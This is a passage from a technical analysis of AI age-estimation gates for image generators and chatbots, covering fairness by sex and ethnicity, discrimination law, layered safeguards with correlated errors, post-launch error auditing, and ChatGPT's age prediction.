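The better estimator has the best results in the table. With a threshold of 25, it misses about as few minors as yoti-003 does at 28, and it rejects fewer adults of either sex. It needs no information about anyone's group. It still misses four times as many girls as boys, but the difference between them has shrunk from 4.8 percentage points to 0.9.

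Relative measures can mislead when used alone. NIST summarises the variation between groups with a Gini coefficient, which is zero when every group has the same rate. At age 17, regula-000 scores a rather unequal 0.59. Hzailu-001 scores a much more equal 0.13, but providers should not prefer it, because it misses between 34% and 68% of 17-year-olds, depending on the group. A provider should look first at the miss rate of the worst-served group, then at the gaps between groups.

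That rule also favours idemia-002 over innovatrics-001, even though innovatrics-001 has a lower average error. Innovatrics-001 misses 22% of 17-year-old West African girls, compared with 7% for idemia-002.

Vendors can sometimes fix a bad result quickly. Neurotechnology's first entry passed 84% of 17-year-old West African boys, and its second passed 10%. But the rate for East Asian boys went from 36% to 37%, so an improvement for one group is not evidence that another group's results have improved.

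*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit of commercial software that classified faces as male or female. The software was wrong about more than 30% of darker-skinned women and almost never wrong about lighter-skinned men. A 2019 follow-up found that the vendors named in the audit had greatly reduced the gap. This work concerned sex, not age, but it suggests that publishing results by group puts useful pressure on vendors.

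The most defensible approach is probably to choose the estimator that performs best for its worst-served group, then set one threshold high enough for that group. Many more young adults will then need the fallback check. Synthetic people have no fallback, so the provider has to decide openly whether the higher threshold justifies blocking more pictures of them.

### Classifiers for nudity and adult content

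A provider with a stricter age rule for sexual images needs a second classifier to decide which images are sexual. If that classifier mistakes non-sexual pictures of women for sexual ones more often than it does for men, the provider will apply the stricter rule to women more often, whatever their age.

There is little current evidence on how much these classifiers' error rates differ between groups. *VModA* (2025), which proposes a system for moderating images, cites Leu, Nakashima and Garcia's 2024 audit of adult-content classifiers. That audit is now out of date because it predates today's multimodal moderation models.

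*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran a standard adult-content detector from 2018 on generated pictures and compared detection rates by gender and race. The study was designed to test whether image models show more of women's bodies, not whether the detector was fair. A higher rate for one group could mean that the image model drew more bare skin or that the detector was more likely to flag that group in equally revealing pictures. People would have to judge the same pictures to separate the two explanations.

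A provider can measure this error without sexual images, using lawful pictures that a panel has judged harmless, such as portraits, sports scenes and beach holidays. It would match the pictures by clothing and pose across groups and count how many the classifier flags in each group.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless pictures of women and 2% of those of men (invented rates), and the provider uses regula-000 with a challenge age of 25 for ordinary pictures and 28 for flagged ones. The challenge age of 25 would already reject 47% of subjects aged 24. The higher challenge age for flagged pictures would raise that share to about 50% for women, and by less than one point for men.

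The result is different if the provider refuses every picture flagged as sexual, the policy that seemed best earlier for a general image service. The gate would then block 10% of harmless pictures of women and 2% of those of men at every age, even for 45-year-old women, whom the age estimator would almost never reject. A provider with this policy should check its adult-content classifier by sex before addressing small differences in the age estimator.

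### Discrimination law

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a service that treats a woman less favourably because she is a woman discriminates directly, and it generally cannot justify this by showing that it had a good purpose. Setting a challenge age of 28 for women and 25 for men would probably be direct discrimination, because if a woman and a man both received an estimate of 26, only the woman would have to show her passport.

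A single threshold that affects one group more heavily may be indirect discrimination, but the company can defend it as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Protecting children is plainly a legitimate aim, so the argument would be about proportionality. A company would have a weak case if it knew its estimator rejected half of East Asian women aged 30 and could have bought a better one at a similar price. The Act also protects adults from age discrimination by services, but it allows a company to justify even direct age discrimination. This matters for a buffer that affects almost only people in their twenties.

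Setting different thresholds for men and women has a close parallel in American law. Oklahoma once let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but men only at 21, citing statistics on drink-driving. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Craig v. Boren* in 1976, although the statistics did show a difference between the sexes. The ruling restricts governments, so a legislature that wanted to require different thresholds by sex would have to address it. Private companies are instead subject to various federal and state civil rights laws.

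In the EU, separate thresholds by ethnicity would also create a legal problem. Guest and colleagues point out that a facial image may reveal racial or ethnic origin, which data protection law treats as sensitive. They find it unclear whether estimating age from faces counts as high-risk "biometric categorisation" under the EU's AI Act. Estimating a user's ethnicity to choose a threshold would be much harder to defend, because the Act bans systems that categorise individuals by inferring their race from biometric data. Providers in the EU therefore appear unable to use ethnicity-specific thresholds when checking users' ages.

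Providers are increasingly expected to audit errors by group, which is different from deciding by group. According to the Aadhaar paper, the international framework for age checks, ISO/IEC 27566-1, calls for parity of outcome errors across demographic groups. Exact parity is usually impossible, so a provider needs to record the gaps it found, the alternatives it tried and its reasons for the threshold it kept. Guest and colleagues note that scholars recommend a child rights impact assessment before anyone deploys an age check.

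It is less clear who could complain about a depicted-person gate. The synthetic woman at the casino table has no rights. But if the gate rejects most pictures of young-looking East Asian women, an East Asian designer may find the tool of little use for making pictures of people like her. Whether that is unlawful discrimination against the designer is an open question, but it is unfair, and a provider can measure the unfairness.

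### Assigning a group to a person who does not exist

A synthetic person has no birthplace or ancestry, and no sex apart from how the picture looks, so a provider can't apply NIST's groups to generated images. As with age, the provider can only go by appearance, and has to decide who or what will judge it.

The prompt is a poor source of sex and ethnicity labels because many prompts mention neither, and an image model may not follow those that do. A classifier is convenient but also makes errors. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* tested three gender classifiers on faces generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 and found that their accuracy varied by race as well as gender. If a classifier often labels women of one ethnicity as men, the audit will count their results with the men's and hide the gap it was meant to find.

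Hanaoka and colleagues decline to use skin tone, although it looks easier to measure because it is visible in the pixels. The Fitzpatrick scale, which AI researchers often use, was made to describe how skin reacts to sunlight and is not an accurate measure of pigmentation. The colour in a photograph also depends on the lighting, the camera and the screen. Most importantly, skin tone is only one of many features an estimator may use, along with the shape of the jaw, cheekbones and eyelids.

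*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) found that naive audits on synthetic images got both the size and the direction of bias wrong in software that scores images for beauty and for how much people will like them. When an image model draws a darker-skinned person, it may also change the lighting, sharpness or pose, and the software may be reacting to those changes. The study recommends using real photographs and isolating the effect of skin tone within each one. It did not test age estimators, but the same confusion could easily arise with them.

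A panel of raters is probably the best source of sex and ethnicity labels for an audit. The raters who guess each synthetic person's age can also record the sex and broad ethnic appearance they perceive, in separate questions that allow "unclear" as an answer. The provider should use these labels only to compare error rates and keep them out of the gate's decisions. It should also report the unclear cases as a separate group, since the estimator may perform worst on people who don't fit the usual categories.

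A panel of raters can miss a bias that it shares with the estimator. If both overestimate the ages of women wearing make-up, their estimates will agree and the audit will show no bias. The Aadhaar paper hints that estimators do learn human impressions of age. On one public set of photographs, its estimator's average error was 4.75 years against true ages and 4.22 years against perceived ages. An audit of uploaded photos therefore needs birth dates as well as a panel.

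Every extra group needs its own test cases. If a provider needs 99 minors to show a miss rate below 3%, it needs 1,188 in total to show the same for each of twelve groups. The Aadhaar test set had more than 283,000 images but only 42 images of 26 transgender people, so its developers rightly declined to report an error rate for that group.

Small samples can also make error rates appear to differ between groups when they don't. If the true miss rate is 5% in all twelve groups and the provider tests 100 minors in each, the worst group will typically show a miss rate of about 9% by chance. The provider should test that group again with new pictures before it changes the threshold or the vendor.

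## Combining several layers of defence

An age estimator is rarely the only safeguard. A provider can also filter the training data, train the model to refuse, screen the prompt, examine the finished picture for other problems and watch how an account behaves. Any of these may stop a picture of a minor that the age estimator misses. But each safeguard also blocks some pictures of adults, and several together protect less than their separate error rates suggest, because they tend to fail on the same pictures.

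### What each layer can catch

| Layer | What it can stop | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The model's skill at drawing a banned subject | Removes lawful skills too; mistakes require retraining |
| Refusal by the model | Requests whose wording or context reveals a problem | Refuses some harmless requests |
| Prompt classifier | The same requests, before the provider pays for a picture | Has no information about the finished picture |
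| Matching against known illegal images | Copies of those images in uploads and training data | Can't recognise new images |
| Output classifiers for sexual content and age | The picture the user would receive | Runs on every picture; rejects young-looking adults |
| Human review | Errors in the cases that software passes on | Slow, expensive and sometimes distressing |
| Account signals | Repeated violations; users who are probably minors | Requires monitoring; one mistake can affect many requests |

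The first layer of defence is filtering the training data. Runway, which makes video models, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it uses image matching, classifiers and language-model moderation to keep sexual content involving minors or adults out of its training data. A provider could go further and try to remove every picture of a child, but one of the most sensitive detectors that Creţu and colleagues tested would miss 610,000 of every ten million such pictures and wrongly remove 35% of the other images. A model trained on the remaining images would probably be bad at drawing family scenes, such as a family breakfast.

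In hash matching, the provider computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded image and compares it with a list of hashes of verified abuse images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, points to lists from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), including one for AI-generated material. Hash matching protects uploads and training data but does almost nothing for outputs, because a newly generated picture isn't on any list.

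Providers need classifiers to detect new abuse images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports on a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that OpenAI released in November 2026. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Changing the existing tool's threshold couldn't have reduced flags that much without missing more abusive uploads. At fal, an early partner, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as abuse material that no list contained.

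Because of the remaining 28%, a person should review flagged content before anyone reports a user. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations get access to the classifier only if they can review flagged content and report it to NCMEC.

At OpenAI, though, human experts look at possible abuse only when a classifier has flagged it, so they can clear an adult who was wrongly flagged but can't find a minor whom the classifier missed. There is also far too much material to review by hand. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. Spending 30 seconds on each of just 0.1% of them would take about 33,000 hours a week, the work of more than 800 full-time staff.

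Account-level measures target users rather than individual images. Anthropic runs classifiers on prompts and completions and may alter a request, warn the user or, in serious cases, suspend or ban the account. Newsroom America reports that ChatGPT now responds to attempts to find abuse material by warning the user, deleting the conversation and pausing access for 24 hours. Repeat violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities.

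### When two layers miss the same minor

Suppose two layers each miss 5% of minors and either one can block the output. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of minors. If the misses are correlated, the general formula is

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. With ρ = 0.3, the result is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475, or about 1.7%, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if the misses were independent. The second layer catches 95% of all minors but only about two-thirds of those the first layer missed.

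The errors of two layers can have a correlation of 0.3 even if the layers don't have much in common. Suppose a tenth of minors look much older than they are, and each layer misses 41% of them but only 1% of other minors. Each layer then misses 5% of minors overall. Even if the layers' errors are independent within each group, 1.7% of minors get past both layers, and nearly all of them are from the older-looking group.

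Adding a second facial estimator helps less than one might hope, because the two tend to make the same errors. If one estimator puts a 17-year-old's age at 27 because of their jaw or make-up, another trained on similar photographs will probably overestimate it too. Blur and bad lighting also affect both.

A text layer makes different mistakes from a face classifier, because a prompt may be vague about age whether or not the resulting face looks old. The results of Creţu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how correlated these mistakes are. On pictures with a visible face, Amazon's face service missed 13.9% of child images and the caption reader missed 32.5%. The combination missed 7.6%, compared with 4.5% if the misses had been independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.19. False alarms were almost independent, with a correlation near 0.05. A provider would have to repeat the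 measurement with its own users' prompts.

Checks at different stages can still make the same errors. OpenAI uses one model to monitor both the inputs and the outputs of ChatGPT Images 2.5, so the two checks probably share some mistakes. In the preceding version, the prompt check caught 77% of violating images and the image check caught 87%. If both checks faced the same images, 3.0% would get past both if the misses were independent, and 7.2% if the misses had a correlation of 0.3.

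Layers may also be weakest for the same group of children. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's new classifier for abuse images caught 61.3% of positive test images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Most facial age estimators in the NIST age test missed West African girls more often than any other group. The tasks and the labels differ, so the two gaps may have different causes. But a provider that uses both kinds of classifier should measure how often they fail together in each group.

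A provider can't use production logs to count the minors whom all the layers miss, because when the prompt check blocks a request, there is no picture for the output check to score. The provider has to get that count by running every layer on every case in its lawful, non-sexual test set, with blocking switched off.

### Three ways to combine two layers

In the simplest design, either layer can block on its own. If each layer wrongly rejects 4% of adults and the errors are independent, the pair rejects 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%. A second design blocks only if both layers agree. The table gives both error rates for each design.

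| Design | Missed, ρ = 0 | Missed, ρ = 0.3 | Rejected, ρ = 0 | Rejected, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 5% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Either layer may block | 0.25% | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Both layers must agree | 9.8% | 8.3% | 0.16% | 1.3% |

*Each layer misses 5% of minors and wrongly rejects 4% of adults.*

If the layers' errors are correlated, each design loses much of its advantage. The miss rate rises when either layer can block an output, and the false-rejection rate rises when both must agree to block it.

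When either layer may block an output, adding an independent second layer lets the provider lower the challenge age, even if that layer is weak. Suppose a policy allows at most 2% of 14- to 17-year-olds to pass, and the first layer is roc-000, the middling estimator from the NIST age test. On its own, roc-000 misses 5.6% of these minors at a challenge age of 25 and 1.2% at 28, so of these two settings the provider needs 28, which rejects 15.7% of adults. Suppose the second layer is a whole-image model that misses 20% of minors and wrongly rejects 2% of adults (invented rates). If the two layers err independently, together they meet the 2% limit at a challenge age of 25, missing 1.1% of minors and rejecting 11.7% of adults.

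At a correlation of 0.3, the same pair has a miss rate of 3.9% at a challenge age of 25, which exceeds the limit. A provider that lowered its challenge age because it assumed independence would unknowingly have weakened the gate.

The umbrella algorithm from the section on maximum error rates can set the challenge age without assuming anything about correlation between the layers. The provider fixes the second layer first, then treats every held-out minor whom that layer blocks as having an estimated age of zero, and sorts the estimates as before. The challenge age will usually be lower than without the second layer, because that layer blocks some of the minors with the highest estimates.

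**Both layers must agree to reject.** The challenge age can be much higher in this design, since the second layer clears most of the adults whom the first would reject. At 31, roc-000 alone rejects 22.1% of adults, but both it and the whole-image model would reject only about 0.4%. However, the whole-image model misses 20% of minors, so no challenge age can bring the combined miss rate below that. This makes the design a poor way to decide whether to release a picture in a high-harm category. It suits penalties such as suspending an account, where a false accusation does serious harm and the picture is already blocked.

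In the third design, a small model runs first. It releases the clear adults, blocks the clear minors and sends the uncertain cases to a larger model or a person. In the invented example below, this second layer misses 5% of the minors it receives and blocks 10% of the adults.

| | Lower release age | Higher release age |
|---|---|---|
| Minors: released / sent on / blocked | 3% / 37% / 60% | 1% / 39% / 60% |
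| Adults: released / sent on / blocked | 90% / 9% / 1% | 80% / 19% / 1% |
| Minors missed in the end | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Adults rejected in the end | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| Traffic sent on, with 1% minors | 9% | 19% |

The second layer can't catch a minor whom the first has released, so the release age sets a minimum for the overall miss rate. The release age should be higher than the challenge age of a single-layer gate, because an adult just below it is checked again and usually passes. A higher release age requires more computing. At 4 billion pictures a week, sending ten more percentage points of traffic to the second layer would mean 400 million more checks, so software has to do nearly all of them.

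### A high challenge age only for sexual content

Most services allow ordinary pictures of children, so they need an age gate only for pictures whose other content makes age matter. A combined rule could apply a challenge age of 28 to pictures that a second classifier flags as sexual, and none to the rest. If that classifier flags 3% of pictures of adults, rightly or wrongly, and the adults in them are typical in age, roc-000 rejects 15.7% of the flagged pictures. That is about 0.5% of all pictures of adults, compared with 15.7% if the challenge age applied to every picture.

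The rule has a weak point. If the sexual-content classifier misses 4% of sexual images, those images skip the age check altogether. Assuming independent errors, the share of sexual images of apparent minors that would pass is

4% + (96% × 1.2%) = 5.2%

Even a perfect age estimator would leave 4%. A provider in this position gains little from setting the challenge age above 28 and should improve the other classifier.

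One remedy is to vary the sexual-content threshold with the age estimate. Suppose a stricter setting misses only 1% of sexual images but flags far more harmless ones, and the provider uses it whenever someone in the picture appears to be under 28. The share missed falls to 1.2% + (98.8% × 1%) = 2.2%, without adding false alarms for people who look clearly older. If the provider also refuses sexual images of adults, as seemed best for a general image service, images of older-looking minors are still checked against the ordinary sexual-content threshold, and the share missed drops to about 1.0%.

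OpenAI uses a rule of this kind in Sora 2. When its classifiers detect a possible minor in an uploaded image or video, it applies tighter safety thresholds to everything the user generates from that upload. The company also tightens thresholds for users it believes are under 18 and for material in Sora's social feed. The rule for uploads makes sense even if it produces many false alarms, because mistaking an adult in a photo for a minor only leads to stricter checks on the output.

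### The fallback check at a user gate

ChatGPT's user gate first estimates age from behaviour. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as general topics of conversation, the times of day someone uses the service and how old the account is. To leave the teen version, an adult verifies their age through Persona, an outside company that requests a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country.

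Using different evidence for the second check is sensible, because an error in estimating someone's age from a selfie has little to do with what they chat about, such as homework, or what time of day they chat.

A fallback check is a form of the design in which both layers must agree before the gate blocks, so it lets more minors through. Suppose the first estimate misses 5% of minors and holds 10% of adults. If 60% of the held adults try the fallback and it accepts 95% of them, the final false-rejection rate is 4.3%. If half of the held minors also try and it wrongly accepts 2% of them, the miss rate rises from 5% to just under 6%. A provider with a 5% limit for the whole process therefore has to set the first challenge age high enough to allow for the fallback's errors. This is usually practical because most of the extra adults held will pass the fallback.

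Adults who have to prove their age lose some privacy. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. This is far better than sending OpenAI a copy of a passport, though confirmation that an adult is over 18 would be enough. In *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) explain that EU guidelines allow platforms to process only the age information strictly necessary for the purpose, and require the least intrusive of equally effective methods. They read EU data protection law as favouring pseudonymous age tokens or one-off estimates over central databases of identity documents.

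They also note that an age-checking service may need parental consent to process a young child's data, but has to know the child's age to tell whether it needs that consent.

Stored documents can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers who compromised a contractor might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review age appeals. Deleting documents early limits how many a breach can expose. If 10,000 people a day upload a document, a company that deletes each one after a week holds 70,000 at any time, while one that keeps them for a year holds 3.65 million. A larger buffer raises the challenge age and sends more people to the fallback, so it also puts more documents at risk.

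Some adults can't verify their age through the fallback. They may have neither a valid document nor a camera, or a selfie may underestimate their age too. OpenAI says that users can verify at any time if an updated prediction moves them out of the adult version, but that age verification isn't available to every account. A provider should count these adults as false rejections, along with those who decline to use the fallback.

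For some content, an age estimate may not be enough, even with a fallback. Lueks and colleagues note that German law allows hardcore pornography only in closed user groups, which in practice means reliably identifying each user and securely authenticating them at every visit. If that rule applies to a generative service, every user has to identify themselves, so the choice of challenge age hardly matters.

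### What laboratories publish

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) contains the fullest published comparison of layers. It reports how GPT-4o's image generator performed with prompt and output blocking alone, and then with the chat model's refusals added. The figures cover all of OpenAI's image policies, except in the last two rows.

| Test prompts | Unsafe outputs: blocking only | Unsafe outputs: with refusals | Wrongful refusals: blocking only | Wrongful refusals: with refusals |
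|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Erotic content, human testers | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Erotic content, automatic | 1.0% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% |

On the human testers' prompts, the extra layer removed about a third of the unsafe outputs that blocking had let through, but it more than doubled wrongful refusals. On the real-world scenarios it removed only about 4% of them. The chat model may be a weak check on these prompts, or its misses may overlap heavily with those of the classifiers. The correlation between their misses can't be calculated without the chat model's miss rate on its own. The results also combine prompt blocking and output blocking, so they don't show which of the two stops more unsafe outputs.

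If 1% of requests seek a violating image, the break-even formula from the section on costs gives about 530 wrongful refusals for each unsafe output prevented using the human testers' figures, and about 100 using the real-world figures. Adversarial test sets tend to include harmless requests that look suspicious, so the estimate of 100 is probably closer to what users experience. But it is based on two differences of 0.3 percentage points, so rounding alone means it could be anywhere from 50 to 200.

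The same document contains rare figures for an age classifier, which sorts uploaded images into photorealistic adult, photorealistic child or neither. OpenAI tuned it to label borderline cases "child". It recognised 97% of the 1,113 child images and 77.6% of the 919 adult ones. At launch, the service refused to edit photos of children, so up to 22% of adults could have been unable to edit a picture of themselves. In the test, 80% of the images labelled "child" showed a child, but if only 1% of uploads showed children, the classifier could stop as many as 23 adults for every child. OpenAI doesn't break down the 3% of missed children by age, and the miss rate is presumably higher for 17-year-olds.

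The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, the predecessor of the current 2.6, gives newer figures. On prompts designed to produce violations, the main 2.5 model showed an unsafe image 1.09% of the time, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0. For sexual content, the rates were 0.52% for 2.5 and 2.07% for 2.0. These percentages would fit a test of 193 prompts in which the new model showed one unsafe image and the old model showed four. In that case, the new model's true rate on such prompts could be as high as 2.4% at 95% confidence. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in unsafe images shown is statistically significant.

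That card gives no rate of wrongful refusals, so a reader can't tell whether the newer system is more accurate or just stricter. The card also has no separate results for images of minors, although OpenAI says it runs additional evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors.

The *Sora 2 System Card* reports both types of error for the output checks on video. OpenAI produced the test videos with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, so these figures measure the checks alone.

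| Risk area | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content, real person's likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

Self-harm has the fewest misses and the most wrongful blocks, which is what a strict threshold would produce. But extremism has fewer misses and fewer wrongful blocks than violence, so either the task or the test videos must have been easier. One of the two sexual-content rows also does better than the other on both errors.

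The rates in the last column should not be combined into one refusal rate, because the harmless examples in each area were probably close to that area's limit. A video of a birthday party is unlikely to resemble a borderline case in any of them. If the errors were independent and every video faced all six rates, about 16% of harmless videos would be refused in at least one area, but this figure is probably too high for ordinary videos. A provider should test the full set of classifiers on ordinary requests to measure how often it refuses harmless ones.

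Little data is published outside these cards. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the makers of other classifiers for abuse images publish no comparable model cards, so no one can tell whether OpenAI's large racial gap is worse than average. For user gates, Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) complains that YouTube's system wrongly caught "countless" accounts belonging to adults, but this is not an error rate. The most useful addition to a system card would be a small table for each age near 18, showing how many test cases each layer missed on its own and how many all the layers missed.

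## Running the gate after launch

A provider tests its gate before launch on pictures whose correct labels it knows, but after launch it has only the classifier's estimate and the gate's decision for each picture. If the gate releases the casino poster at an estimated age of 26, the log doesn't show whether a panel would have judged the woman to be 17. To find out how often the gate makes such errors, the provider has to label some of the live cases itself.

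### Estimating both error rates from a sample

The simplest method is to draw random samples of released and held pictures and have trained reviewers judge them without seeing the classifier's age estimate or the gate's decision. Suspected abuse images don't belong in these samples and go through the company's legal procedure instead. But misses can be very rare. If one released picture in 10,000 shows an apparent minor, reviewers must look at about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

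Providers can review more pictures near the threshold, where errors are more common. They can then correct for the uneven sampling by giving each reviewed picture a weight equal to the number of pictures in its age band divided by the number reviewed in that band. In this invented example, a gate with a challenge age of 25 handles a million pictures in a month.

| Estimated age | Verdict | Pictures | Reviewed | Judged minors | Weight | Estimated minors |
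|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 or over | released | 800,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 800 | 800 |
| 25 to under 28 | released | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 22 to under 25 | held | 60,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 60 | 2,400 |
| Under 22 | held | 40,000 | 500 | 150 | 80 | 12,000 |

The gate missed an estimated 1,800 of 16,200 minors, a miss rate of 11.1%. It held about 85,600 of 983,800 adults, a false-rejection rate of 8.7%. Without the weights, the provider would have understated the miss rate at 5.5% (11 of the 201 minors its reviewers found) and overstated the false-rejection rate at about 40%. The weighted sample also gives a base rate of 1.6%, which the provider could only guess before launch.

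The single minor in the top band counts for 800. If the reviewers had happened to find none there, the estimated miss rate would be 6.5%, and if they had found three it would be 19%. So the provider shouldn't put nearly all its reviews next to the threshold. Jerzy Neyman, of the Neyman–Pearson approach, showed in 1934 that the best split of a fixed number of reviews is in proportion to

band size × √[p × (1 − p)]

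where p is the share of minors in the band. For counting misses in this example, that means about five reviews in the top band for every two in the band below it. A picture just above the threshold is still about three times as likely to get a review as one far above it.

When misses are rare, reviewers' mistakes can outnumber them. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of adults minors, they will mislabel about ten of 1,000 pictures from the top band, and the weights will turn those ten into 8,000 misses that never happened. A second panel should check every released picture that a reviewer labels as showing a minor, which takes little work because there are few of them. It should also check some of those labelled adult. Mixing pictures from the panel-labelled test set into the review queue shows how often each reviewer errs.

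This doesn't work for a user gate, because reviewers can't see the user. The provider can ask a random sample of accepted users to prove their age, but minors have a good reason to decline. Suppose it asks 1,000 people and 600 comply, of whom six, or 1%, are minors. If a tenth of the 400 who declined are also minors, then minors make up 4.6% of the full sample. The provider should publish the range of estimates, and it should weigh the loss of privacy for people who have done nothing to prompt a check.

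### What appeals leave out

Appeals are cheaper than reviews, but they reveal only the false rejections that users contest. They don't reveal missed minors, because users don't appeal pictures that the gate lets through. If users in the example above successfully contested 4,280 of the 85,600 wrongly held pictures, a provider that relied on appeals would estimate its false-rejection rate at 0.4% instead of the actual 8.7%.

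Some adults leave instead of appealing. TechRadar quotes a ChatGPT user who would cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. OpenAI would record a lost customer but no false rejection.

The share who appeal can also differ between groups. If 30% of wrongly rejected men appeal and 10% of wrongly rejected women do, equal numbers of appeals mean that the gate wrongly rejected three times as many women as men. A random sample of held cases can reveal this difference. Appeals are still useful for spotting change if the appeals process stays the same, because a longer form will also reduce them.

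Successful appeals against a user gate confirm that some users are adults, but those users aren't a random sample of adults. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has verified their age, which limits further profiling. A provider with this policy can't test later versions of its model on those accounts without breaking the policy, so it has to rely on predictions it made before each verification.

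### When to recalibrate

The share of cases a gate holds is easy to track daily, but it can change for several reasons. To tell them apart, the provider runs a fixed set of stored pictures through the classifier each week. It also runs a fixed set of harmless prompts through the image model and has the classifier estimate ages in the new pictures. If the estimates for the stored pictures change, the classifier has changed. If they stay the same but the estimates for the new pictures change, the image model has changed. If neither set of estimates changes but the gate still holds more pictures, the users or their requests have probably changed.

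| Event | How it shows in the data | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier version | Different estimates for the stored pictures | Reset the threshold on held-out data before release |
| New image model | Different estimates for new pictures from the fixed prompts | Label new pictures with a panel, then recalibrate |
| Shift in users or requests | Both fixed sets stable, but a different mix of estimates or subjects | Re-estimate the base rate and the age mix |
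| New legal line | No change at all | Relabel the test set and recount both errors |
| Complaints from one group | More upheld appeals per 1,000 held cases in that group, perhaps with a flat average | Test new cases from that group |

A change in the legal age cutoff is the easiest change to overlook, because it won't show up on a dashboard. Somebody has to track the law and tell the people who run the gate when it changes.

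Small daily changes in the share of cases held are usually noise. If a gate holds 10% of 10,000 cases a day, that share will typically vary by about 0.3 percentage points by chance, so 10.4% is within the normal range, while 11% is worth investigating. A change in the share of minors can matter even when the gate's error rates stay the same. If that share doubles, the number of missed minors doubles too, and a provider using a cost ratio may need a higher challenge age.

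### The threshold record

A provider should write down why it chose its threshold, because otherwise the next team won't be able to defend it or change it safely. An invented record for gambling scenes might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep people who look under 18 out of generated gambling scenes |
| Legal test | Company policy on apparent age: "minor" if at least three viewers in ten say under 18. UK gambling ads follow a separate limit of 25 |
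| Data | 299 pictures of apparent 14- to 17-year-olds and 2,000 of apparent adults, with the image model and classifier versions |
| Target | At most 3% of apparent 14- to 17-year-olds released, at 95% confidence |
| Chosen value | Release only if the estimate is above 26.3 |
| Errors by group | 2 of 150 girls and 1 of 149 boys released; 12% of adults rejected, including 70% of those aged 18 to 24 |
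| Approved by | The head of child safety, by name, with any objections attached |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or sooner if any event in the previous table occurs |

Lueks and colleagues list five criteria that European Commission guidelines use to assess an online platform's age checks: accuracy, reliability, robustness, non-intrusiveness and non-discrimination. The invented record covers accuracy and part of non-discrimination. To cover the other three for a user gate in the EU, the provider would need to explain how the check performs outside the laboratory, how well it resists attempts to fool it, and why no less intrusive method would be as effective.

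Regulators may read these records. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an Australian bill would let the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, demand board minutes and internal emails. The bill would also double the maximum fine to A$99 million. A company that had quietly lowered its threshold to win back adult customers might have to hand over its emails about that decision and justify it.

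### OpenAI's age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced the rollout of age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The model uses both the user's behaviour and stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). When the user's age is in doubt, ChatGPT defaults to the teen version. This default works like a buffer, but OpenAI did not give the buffer's size or any error rate.

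The error rates come from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported the miss rate of about 12% mentioned earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, that rate applied only "at times", so it may have changed since. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) cites the Financial Times for an error rate of about 10%, which it describes as one user in ten.

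The 10% and 12% figures could be two versions of the same miss rate, or they could measure different things. Suppose ChatGPT had a billion weekly users, 100 million of them minors. An error rate of 10% across all users would mean 100 million mistakes. If 12 million of those were missed minors, the other 88 million would be adults placed in the teen version, or nearly 10% of adults. If the 10% refers only to minors, it doesn't measure how often adults are misclassified.

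An outside test suggests that the gate can miss some teenagers completely. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers from the US non-profit Common Sense Media posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on topics such as middle-school homework and starting puberty. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even after testers gave their age as 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

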